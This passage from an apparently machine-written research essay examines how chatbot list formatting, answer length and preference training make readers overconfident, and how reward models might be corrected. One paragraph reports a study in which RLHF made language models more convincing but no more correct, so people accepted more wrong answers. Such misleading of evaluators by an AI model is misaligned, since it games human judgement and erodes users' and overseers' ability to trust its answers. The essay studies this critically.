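These weights are rough, since they treat the median answers of different groups as if they came from one person, but they show how much knowledge helps. Suppose the councillor believes from experience that "other" covers 30 per cent of cases. With λ at 0.5, splitting the four named causes would lower her estimate for "other" from 25 to 21 per cent. With λ at 0.25, it would fall only from 27.5 to 25. The estimate of a newcomer who knows as little about housing as the students knew about Jakarta would fall from 20 to 11. People probably ask chatbots most often about subjects they know little about, where the effect is largest.

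Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would top the next ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that one option didn't raise the probability people gave it, but giving each school a separate branch did. Fischhoff and colleagues had similarly found that adding detail to their trees made little difference, while splitting one branch in two made it seem more important. These results suggest that a chatbot could mention alcohol and drugs within a single item on addiction without leading readers to give addiction more weight. But the schools were all obvious candidates, and naming less obvious possibilities, such as the serious conditions in the headache case, can make a difference even within one sentence.

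A question's wording can suggest a division without stating it. Fox and colleagues report that students gave a median probability of 30 per cent when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but 15 per cent when asked whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a mostly successful replication of the study that produced this result, though with weaker effects and no consistent effect on some items. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people still lean towards an even split when they can answer with a range instead of a single number.

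A similar tendency affects how people weigh goals and divide money. When business students compared job offers, they gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Other students, who were shown it as two items, "stability of the firm" and "personal job security", gave them weights of 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 in total. University employees who divided imaginary retirement savings between two funds often split them evenly, whatever the funds held. The councillor might likewise split a homelessness budget evenly among the headings in the chatbot's list. If two headings cover addiction and one covers housing, addiction could get two thirds of the money.

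In many of these experiments, including the one on cars, people divided 100 per cent, or a fixed sum, among separate items. This method suits cars, which usually fail to start for one reason at a time, much better than it suits homelessness. In the earlier example of a town with too few homes, the clinic prevented no cases by itself and three once the new homes were built, so no fixed share of the cases belonged to illness. The experiments show that a list can distort beliefs about which causes are missing and how much each one matters, but they do not test whether a list leads people to believe that the causes act independently.

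### Longer explanations

Researchers wrote the lists in those experiments, and studies of chatbots' answers have mostly looked at other features, such as length and wording. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, participants read a model's answer to a question, with a short explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

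Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. Users don't normally see these figures. The models' confidence was much better calibrated than people's, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

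The choice of questions probably exaggerates this gap. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Someone who knew from experience that chatbots usually do better would look overconfident here. But that can't easily explain why people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on this measure, while people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

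In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's discrimination score was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

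How sure the model sounded also strongly affected how certain readers became, which can help them judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In these ratings, people's calibration and discrimination were better than with ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, though, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Raters tend to mark down answers that express doubt, so preference training may make models less likely to express it, even when their confidence is low.

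None of this involved lists, but an answer that covers more items is usually longer. If length has the same effect on open questions, the councillor will be more confident after reading two sentences on each of five causes than after reading two sentences on one cause, whether or not the extra causes are real. Steyvers and colleagues tested only questions with short answers, and they say longer open-ended questions need separate study.

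### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) looked at both what people do with an answer and how sure they feel. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer, and whether it linked to sources.

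Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, including the wrong ones. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Each feature made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Not asking one might be a serious loss for the councillor, because she needs to ask how the causes affect each other.

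People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers used contradictions that arose naturally, and only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. But it suggests how dividing an answer into sections could hide its mistakes. "Addiction is the main cause" and "most cases would disappear if there were enough homes" are hard to reconcile, and a writer who had to join them in one sentence would probably notice the conflict. If the two claims were under separate headings, the writer might miss it. Kim and colleagues didn't compare layouts, so this is a guess.

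### Scores for each part of an answer

Some recent studies add displays of uncertainty to a chatbot's answers, and one of them tests a display that also divides the answer into parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a model that was wrong half the time. One group saw the answer alone, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw the less certain words shaded red. The fourth group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and separate arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

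People who saw the divided version clicked on fewer of the links in the answer (32 against 56 per cent) and ran fewer web searches (25 against 34 per cent) than the group with no scores. Another analysis in the paper implies a rate of link clicks for the divided version much lower than the reported 32 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. One participant explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

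The divided version did not make people more certain, however. Their confidence in their own answers averaged 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 in the group with no scores, and confidence in the model was about the same in every group. They were also right about as often, 65 per cent of the time against 66. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram helped people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, checking less did them no harm on these questions. People may also have checked less because a well-organised answer felt complete.

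The result doesn't establish whether lists have this effect, because the diagram changed the division, the layout and the method of calculating the scores all at once. The diagram also showed which arguments supported or opposed the claim, which a plain list of causes does not.

Confidence scores for separate parts of an answer can mislead readers even when each score is accurate. If a chatbot correctly gives each of five causes a 90 per cent chance of being right, and its errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent. A reader who sees 90 per cent five times may well feel 90 per cent sure of the whole list. The scores also leave out any interaction between causes that the list doesn't mention.

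Readers sometimes doubt how the parts of an answer fit together. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people read long answers from a model and marked whatever seemed uncertain, including words, sentences, whole passages and relations between statements. One reader asked how something already observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. The researchers then built a tool that collects doubtful points, explains each one and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than ordinary confidence markers did. A tool like this could in principle flag a missing connection between two causes, but the conflict between the dates was visible in the answer, which made it much easier to spot than something the answer leaves out.

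### Confidence after preference training

Most of these studies take the chatbot's answers as given, so they can't show whether preference training makes readers more certain. Steyvers and colleagues think it might, because raters prefer long, detailed explanations and training would reproduce that preference. They also suggest that a model may instead commit to an answer and then write whatever text best fits it. They didn't test models from before preference training, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

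*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared how people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Participants had between three and ten minutes to decide whether answers were correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems.

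This is direct evidence that preference training can make people misjudge a model's answers more often. It doesn't show which features of the answers were responsible, and both tasks had right answers that the researchers could check. People with more time might also have caught more of the errors.

The experiments on confidence give fairly good evidence that extra items and extra length affect what people believe, but no evidence that layout does so by itself. The experiments with fault trees and doctors' lists varied which possibilities people saw named, and Steyvers and colleagues varied length and wording. None of them compared the same sentences with and without bullets.

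This matters because reward models seem to favour length more than people do, but favour list formatting about as often as people do. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could make the councillor too sure of its answer just by covering more causes at greater length. Asking for the same answer in prose would remove the bullets, but she would still read about the same causes, probably at the same length.

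## Attempts to reduce the habit

Readers can ask for prose when they use a model. Developers can act earlier, by correcting the reward model, fitting it to individual users or writing rules about format. Any of these measures could change an answer's layout, but it would reduce overstated separability only if it also changed how the answer divides its subject, or at least what it says about how the parts are connected.

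### A separate score for format

Zhang and colleagues, who showed how easily a reward model picks up a preference for lists, also tried to remove one. Their corrected reward model gives each answer two scores, *r*<sup>A</sup> for quality and *r*<sup>D</sup> for format. In training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer won. For a chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the loss is

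$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r^A(x,y_w) + r^D(x,y_w) - r^A(x,y_l) - r^D(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss shrinks as the chosen answer's total rises above the rejected answer's. On its own, it leaves open which of the two scores carries the preference for lists, so a second term settles that:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = |\rho(r^A, n)| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

Here *n* is the number of list items in an answer and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with *n* and the format score rises closely with it. For example, if the correlation with *n* is 0.5 for the quality score and 0.1 for the format score, the term equals 0.4. If training moves these correlations to 0 and 0.9, it falls to −0.9. Training minimises the first loss plus λ times the second, and a developer can then discard the format score and use only the quality score. (The paper says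 in one place that the format score was kept for evaluation, which is probably a slip.) Leaderboards that control for style use a similar idea.

Many batches contain no example of a rare feature such as bold type, which makes the correlation unstable. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs that contained the feature and skipped the second term for the rest. They also tried a simpler remedy, which was to delete every pair in which an answer contained a list or bold type.

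The table shows how often each reward model preferred the version with a list, and its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. The researchers first removed benchmark pairs in which only one answer had a list or bold type. All figures are percentages:

| Training | List win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
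| Two scores, λ = 0.1, grouped | 54.0 | 98.4 | 72.9 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Two scores, λ = 0.2, not grouped | 55.0 | 92.7 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 84.8 |
| Two scores for lists and bold, λ = 0.2, grouped | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

In the settings that corrected only for lists, the list win rate fell to between 54 and 57 per cent. With 200 test pairs, 54 per cent is hard to distinguish from neutral. The best settings barely reduced accuracy. Deleting training pairs removed the preference just as well, but it discarded 57 per cent of them, and accuracy fell by about 4 to 8 points in every category.

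The correction also changed how the reward model ranked eight existing chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, while Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. Format had evidently affected the original ranking, although nobody knows the true order.

This method works on layout. The two answers in each test pair divide the subject in the same way, so a neutral result doesn't show whether the model still favours extra division. The training term counts list items, so it could weaken the reward for an answer that lists ten causes of homelessness instead of five. But if the same ten causes were given in plain paragraphs, the count would be zero and the correction would have no effect.

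### Training pairs in which the list loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by training them further on new examples. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature they wanted to correct, and had GPT-4o add the feature to only the rejected answer. For example, if the rejected answer was a weak paragraph about exercise, GPT-4o rewrote it as a list, and the better paragraph remained the preferred answer. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from the old.

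Across the five features, the models' average rate of disagreement with most people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. But for list formatting, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent. The original models had preferred structured answers about as often as people did, so weakening that preference increased disagreement. The new pairs may have contributed to this, because the list was always in the rejected answer. Adding lists to some of the chosen answers would have given the models examples of good answers with lists too.

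The correction for vagueness worked much better, reducing disagreement by 22.8 points, the most of any feature. It may also be more relevant to overstated separability, because the vague answers covered many aspects of a subject thinly. However, GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so the models may partly have learned to recognise its way of being vague. They also learned to prefer more specific answers, but those answers didn't necessarily explain how the parts were connected.

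### Whether neutrality is a correction

The rise in disagreement over lists raises the question of what these corrections should aim for. If a reward model is meant to represent people's preferences, it should give structure the bonus of about 1.1 points that matches raters' choices, and a model that neither rewards nor penalizes structure is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues reply that even a format preference that people really hold can cause trouble in training, because a chatbot can add a list much more easily than it can improve its content. The earlier formula for fully trained models supports their argument, since at β = 0.1 even a smaller bonus raised the share of lists from 27 to almost 100 per cent.

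But a neutral score doesn't match what people want either. By the same formula, the share of lists would stay at 27 per cent, so the format would depend on the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, not on the raters' preferences. A bonus of about 0.21 points would produce lists in 75 per cent of answers. A developer with two scores could aim for this by giving the format score a small weight instead of discarding it. Real training stops well short of the formula's limit, so the developer would have to find the right weight by experiment.

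Getting the overall share of lists right would help little if the lists went to the wrong questions. In the earlier example, raters chose lists 75 per cent of the time for recipes but only 27.5 per cent of the time for questions about rent. An accurate reward model would add 1.1 points for a list in a recipe answer and subtract about 1 point for one in a rent answer. Making the model neutral between lists and prose on every question would remove both adjustments, including the one that favours prose for the rent questions, where causes interact.

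Zhang and colleagues' second term is less strict than this because it pools answers to many different questions. A quality score could satisfy it by favouring lists for recipes and prose for rents, or the reverse, as long as the two tendencies cancelled out. Their test also pooled the questions, so a win rate near 50 per cent could hide either pattern. Reporting the win rate separately for subjects with strong and weak interactions would be an easy improvement.

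### Fitting the format to the person

Another option is to adjust the reward model to each user. Movva and colleagues tested this on the Community Alignment data. They estimated the average preference for paragraphs over lists from the raters who had judged the fewest conversations. They then gave each of the more active raters a personal weight for that preference, in place of the single weight in their main regression. Each personal weight started at the average, so one or two choices moved it only slightly, and consistent choices moved it further.

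After 16 conversations per rater, the model's chance of ranking a pair of outcomes correctly had risen by up to 1.1 percentage points on conversations it had not seen. The gain is statistically reliable but small, as one would expect from adjusting a single feature on which most raters have similar preferences. The researchers needed fewer conversations when they picked those in which the two answers differed most in layout. A chatbot could similarly show a new user two versions of the same answer and ask which she prefers.

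Movva and colleagues chose this feature partly because it is safe to personalise. A model that adapted to each user's politics might tell people what they already believe, whereas giving someone paragraphs instead of bullets carries little risk. That is true of layout, but if a councillor likes lists, a personal weight would add them to answers about homelessness as readily as to travel plans. If she prefers paragraphs, the model might still give her five separate causes, one per paragraph. The weight reflects what she likes to read, and she may not know which format helps her understand a problem.

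### Developers' written rules

Developers also describe in writing how their chatbots should format answers. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public account of how the company wants its models to behave, included a setting called "interactive", which was on by default (OpenAI, 2024). The model would normally use Markdown and a chatty style with clarifying questions when the setting was on, and would keep formatting to a minimum when it was off. At least some of the formatting in chatbots' answers was therefore deliberate rather than an accident of training.

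OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a later version of the spec with a section on appropriate style. It mentioned "neat bullet points" alongside code snippets and voice conversations, and described the goal as clarity and usability.

The October 2026 revision dropped much of the detailed style guidance and organised the rest around five values, including honesty and support for human agency, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect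 the document.

Removing style rules won't necessarily reduce the number of lists. Without a written rule, a model's use of lists depends on its training, and the way reward models score format seems to vary too little with the question. Removing the rules could therefore give raters' average taste more influence over format.

The new values may matter more than the missing style rules, because they apply to what an answer claims. According to Newsroom America's summary, honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An answer that presents five causes of homelessness as complete and independent, when the model has good reason to think otherwise, goes against both values, with or without bullets. But values this broad are much harder to train and check than a limit on bullets, and OpenAI is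 testing new training methods for them.

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude includes a rule against bullets in most prose. A rule like this is easy to follow and check, but it does not stop the model from dividing a problem into separate points.

### Asking for a different format

Users can override many of these defaults with an instruction. Freeburg's test of twelve assistants suggested that a plain request for prose usually works, at least for visible formatting. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task by testing whether models can reliably depart from their own habits when an instruction contains several demands at once.

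They first had ten models answer 910 questions without formatting instructions and recorded which of 66 features each answer contained. They then wrote 5,000 versions of the questions, each with three formatting demands, such as a ban on bullets, a required table or a particular kind of ending. A ban on bullets counted as a correction if the model had used bullets in its free answer. Otherwise, the model could comply with the ban by answering as before.

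A correction succeeded only if the model made it in every version of the question that called for it, which was about four versions on average. The table gives results for four of the ten models, in per cent:

| Model | All three demands met in one answer | One habit corrected every time | Three habits corrected every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
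| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 63.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 56.3 | 54.8 | 16.2 |

These rates understate how well models follow everyday requests, because Gao and colleagues discarded the versions that models found easiest. Habits also explain less of the failure than the table might suggest. When the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one demand at a time, it met 86.8 per cent of those that went against its habits and 91.3 per cent of those that matched them, a difference of only 4.5 points. Most of the difficulty comes from the demands themselves and from having to satisfy them all repeatedly.

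The councillor can therefore expect a simple request for prose to work most of the time. If she also bans headings and closing summaries, the answer is more likely to break one of her rules.

Better instructions can help. Gao and colleagues added the same note to every prompt for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, instructing it to identify each demand, plan the simplest structure that met them all, leave out unrequested content, and check the answer before giving it. The share of answers that met all three demands rose from 52.8 to 65.2 per cent. But leaving out unrequested content might make an explanation of homelessness worse, since few people think to ask how the causes interact.

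Some of the 66 features concern organisation more than appearance, such as grouping material by type, linking causes to effects, and setting out what happens under different conditions. Two language models judged whether an answer had the required feature. They did not check whether the groups were distinct or the causal links were real, and an answer could pass by inventing a condition. Gao and colleagues warn that following a format does not make an answer factually correct.

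The councillor might do better to ask directly which causes change the effect of others, which ones overlap, and what the list leaves out. The practitioner who improved a model's causal diagram by rewriting its instructions had some success with this approach. But it depends on the user suspecting that something is missing, and a tidy answer may make that less likely.

### Rewarding the connections

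Developers could avoid relying on the user by rewarding answers that state important interactions. To do this, they could adapt Bharadwaj and colleagues' method of adding training pairs. In a pair about homelessness, both answers would have the same layout and cover the same causes, but only the preferred answer would state that treatment helps little until there are enough homes. Half of the pairs would use lists and half prose, so that layout gave no clue to the right choice.

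The training data would also need pairs in which the worse answer claims an interaction that doesn't exist. Otherwise, the reward model could learn to favour any answer with a phrase such as "these factors are deeply connected", and the chatbot would soon add it to every answer. The simulated towns proposed earlier could supply both kinds of pair, because their designers know which causes interact. In a town where treatment works equally well with or without new homes, the preferred answer should be the one that considers the two separately.

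Similar pairs could cover the other ways of overstating how separable a problem is. An answer with a note that it omits a cut in housing benefit would rank above one in which the five causes are presented as complete, provided the cut mattered. An answer with a caveat about its own division, such as that job loss and debt often overlap, would rank higher only for towns where they do.

Reducing the habit might take a manageable number of examples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a few hundred pairs were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for lists. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had apparently preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (random guessing would score 25), and it kept its other abilities.

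Lists and refusals are easy to recognise from a few words, but a true claim that two parts of a problem interact can look exactly like a false one. A reward model would have to use the facts in the prompt to tell them apart, which probably takes many more examples and a more capable model. Stating an interaction also takes an extra sentence, and reward models already score longer answers higher. The losing answer would therefore need an extra sentence that is accurate but unimportant. Otherwise the training could teach the chatbot to write more.
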